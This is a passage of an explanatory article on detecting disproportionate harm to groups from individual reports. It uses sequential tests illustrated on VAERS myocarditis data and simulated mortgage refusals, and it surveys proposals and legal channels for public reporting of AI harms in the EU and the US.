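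A sequential test requires stronger evidence, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often the analyst checks the reports. The paper adapts two kinds of sequential test. One keeps a running count of each group's reports and compares it with a threshold that allows for repeated checking. The other works like a series of bets.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people exposed and β is 2, so the question is whether the group sends more than 20% of the reports. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that it does. Each report from the group multiplies her money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the bet is fair, since 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If the group sends fewer, she tends to lose. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that in a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning $1 into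 $290 is at most 1 in 290. An official who tests 29 groups and flags a group only when its bet reaches $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of raising any false alarm. If a group sends 40% of the reports, the gambler's money reaches $290 after just under 60 reports on average.

The number of reports needed grows slowly with the number of groups tested. Testing 29,000 combinations of groups and side effects, instead of 29 groups, would raise the target to $290,000, which takes about 125 reports to reach, a little over twice as many. Small groups are a bigger difficulty, because when a system harms two groups to the same degree, the test tends to flag the larger one first.

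### Vaccine side effects

The researchers tried the method on a case with a known answer. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines against Covid-19 occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Patients, doctors and manufacturers report side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database, and the government also tracks how many people in each age group receive a vaccine. The researchers applied the method to the myocarditis reports in the order they had arrived, testing 29 groups defined by age and sex.

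They assumed that no group made mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. If so, a group that was over-represented more than twofold must have included some real cases. They also ran the test with this limit, β, set at 2.5 and 3. In every version, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, on dates ranging from 22 February to 20 April 2021. The lowest figures came from a version whose protection against false alarms is only approximate, while the two strict versions needed at least 61 reports.

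By June 2021, VAERS held 1,226 reports of myocarditis after mRNA vaccines, according to the systematic review *Myocarditis after COVID‐19 mRNA vaccination*, so the test needed between 3% and 9% of that total. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, because doctors had published case reports in early 2021. The test was therefore a faster way to confirm an existing suspicion. The case reports may also have led doctors to look harder for myocarditis in young men, which would raise b. Since the test still flagged the group at β = 3, publicity alone could explain the result only if reports per case had risen to more than three times the average.

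The researchers also had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated, because the government published vaccination figures by age and by sex, but not by both together. They multiplied the two shares, which assumes that men made up the same share of vaccinated people at every age.

### Mortgage refusals

No reports about mortgages existed, so the researchers simulated some. In 2021, the news site The Markup found large racial disparities in American loan approvals among applicants with similar finances. US law requires lenders to disclose loan application data, so the number of people exposed was known. The researchers took 183,000 refused applicants at three of the largest lenders and defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and wanted the method to flag any group whose risk was 20% above average.

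The experiments covered three patterns of reporting. In the first, people with healthy finances were the most likely to report. In the second, everyone reported, and in the third, people with the worst finances were the most likely to. With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after 403 to 638 reports on average, equal to 0.2% to 0.35% of the number of refused applicants. The first group it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7. With β at 1.8, the test needed 4,629 to 16,425 reports, equal to up to 9% of the number of refused applicants, and the flagged groups had a relative risk of 1.8 to 2.

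The researchers had the full data, so they could calculate b in each simulation. It was 1.4 in the most favourable pattern, 2.3 when everyone reported, and 2.7 in the worst pattern. The simulations included no campaigns. Some groups sent many reports per harm because they had many refused applicants with poor finances, whose reports did not count as harms. With b at 2.7, guaranteeing a relative risk of 1.2 would require β to be 3.24, far above any value the researchers tried.

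The alarms were still mostly right. In 34 of the 35 combinations of test, β and reporting pattern that raised an alarm, the first group flagged had an average relative risk of at least 1.47. In the other combination it was 1.05, which is hardly a disparity. The method therefore seems good at finding groups worth investigating, but an official shouldn't quote β/b as a finding unless she has independent evidence about b.

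### What happens after an alarm

Vaccine regulators treat an alarm as the start of an investigation. In April 2021, the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency began reviewing suspected myocarditis cases from Israel and Europe, according to *Disentangling a Thorny Issue*. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration reviewed more than a thousand reports of myocarditis and pericarditis, a related inflammation. They confirmed 699 cases, according to *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era*. On 23 June 2021, the CDC included these conditions in its assessment of the vaccines' benefits and risks. The vaccines stayed in use with a warning.

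Researchers then measured the rate among people whose medical records they could follow. *The Importance of Vaccination in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that a study of a large Israeli health system found 2.13 cases per 100,000 vaccinated people, with the highest rate among males aged 16 to 29. VAERS had received 1,226 reports for 296 million doses, or roughly 0.8 per 100,000 people at about two doses each. The countries and definitions differ, but the comparison suggests that well under half of the cases reached VAERS. Counting the reports would therefore have understated the risk, although they had correctly shown which group was most at risk.

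### Aggregated individual reporting

In a paper updated in June 2026, Dai and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI, called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain results lead to action. They knew of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that did all three.

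Dai and colleagues argue that analysing reports together matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. As far as Dai and colleagues know, patterns in these complaints have never led to enforcement or legislation, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. Australia's welfare department similarly handled Robodebt complaints one debt at a time.

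Two projects outside government have drawn statistics from data that individuals contributed. Mozilla gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendation algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people outside the English-speaking world were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed the algorithm because of the study. FairFare collects pay data from rideshare drivers, and its statistics contributed to legislation.

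What reports can achieve depends on who collects them. A company that collects reports about its own product knows how many people use it and can fix it, but it can also keep the results to itself. A charity can publish what it finds, but it can't change the product and usually doesn't know how many people use it. Charities also run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked drivers' pay, no longer exists. A hospital that buys an AI tool is in between. One hospital system collected clinicians' feedback on an AI program that writes up medical appointments, and the researchers found that the program tended to make mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital could warn its staff and press the supplier for a correction.

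Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports are a biased source, since people who have no trouble do not report, some people may flood the system with false reports, and others won't know the system exists. They regard these as design problems that only a real system can reveal. That is reasonable for finding faults, but reporting rates will remain a difficulty even in a well-designed system, because people's willingness to complain changes with the news.

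### What public involvement adds to measurement

Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue that affected people can also help researchers design evaluations and interpret the results. Nathan Matias runs the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit. They reply to scientists who accept that involving the public is fair but fear it makes the science worse.

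HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) summarises a paper describing five ways community engagement can make the science better. People who disagree about a system can agree in advance to accept the outcome of a test, a condition the paper calls equipoise. Patients can point out that a fall in healthcare costs may mean people have stopped going to the doctor, so cost is a poor measure of health. Affected people can also suggest explanations for a system's behaviour, catch biased predictions and help interpret the findings.

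The analysis of complaints against the Chicago police is a good example of these methods. The police department published only its own summaries of the complaints until 2020, when a court ordered it to release the texts. The Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, recruited hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise them. Its data director and a data scientist from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) then trained a machine learning model on the volunteers' labels to sort the rest. According to HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), the department had often classified incidents as improper searches when the volunteers labelled them as sexual assault or rape.

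Any statistical test of reports depends on how someone has categorised them. A test using the department's own categories would have counted too few sexual assaults, however carefully it allowed for repeated checking. The volunteers may have counted too many, since people who choose to read complaints against the police are probably critical of the police. But others could check their labels against the text, which was impossible while the department published only summaries. Price's broader conclusion that public involvement improves AI science is less well supported, because both HRDAG articles come from her own organisation and she doesn't compare similar evaluations done with and without the public's help.

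### Complaint channels for AI in 2026

The EU's AI Act lets "any natural or legal person" complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision. A complainant must therefore allege a breach of the law, not just harm. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems by sixteen months, so for many systems there is not yet much to breach.

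Where a complaint goes depends on the system. The European Commission's AI Office has an online tool for complaints about AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, and about AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complainants must identify themselves, say where the incident happened and describe the breach in detail. Only people who work for or with an AI company can report anonymously, through a separate tool. National authorities handle the other systems, so a complaint about a new version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model would go to a Dutch authority. EU countries had to name these authorities by August 2025, but Denmark still had not done so a year later, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens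 gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

Incident databases cover more kinds of harm but contain fewer first-hand accounts. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, but the OECD's monitor collects news headlines automatically, so affected people can't file with it. Dai and colleagues observe that these collections support only rough counts of news events by type and severity. For example, one entry recorded that New Orleans police had used banned facial recognition software. It described a police decision rather than a software error, so a count of such entries doesn't show how often the software misidentifies people.

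American state laws mostly leave reporting to the companies. California also requires its Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but only about critical incidents covered by its law on the most advanced models. A parent's report of a child's harmful conversation with a chatbot would normally not qualify, though the state's companion chatbot law lets injured users sue.

| Channel | Can affected people file? | Is the number of people exposed known? |
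|---|---|---|
| VAERS (vaccines) | Yes | Yes, by age and by sex |
| EU AI Office complaints tool | Yes, by name, for some systems | Total users of very large platforms only |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Yes, where the country has named one | Usually not |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, but mostly news reports | No |
| OECD monitor | No | No |
| California and New York laws on advanced models | In California, for critical incidents only | No |
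| California companion chatbot law | No, but they can sue | No |

Officials could not run the Berkeley test today with data from any of the AI channels. Another EU law makes very large platforms publish how many Europeans use them, but that total includes people who never use the AI features and isn't broken down by group. California's companion chatbot law will come closest, because from July 2027 companies must send the state a yearly count of the times they referred users to crisis services. If companies also reported the number of users in each age band, officials could compare teenagers' share of the referrals with their share of the users. Companies that don't ask for ages would have to estimate them, and Congress is still debating whether they should.
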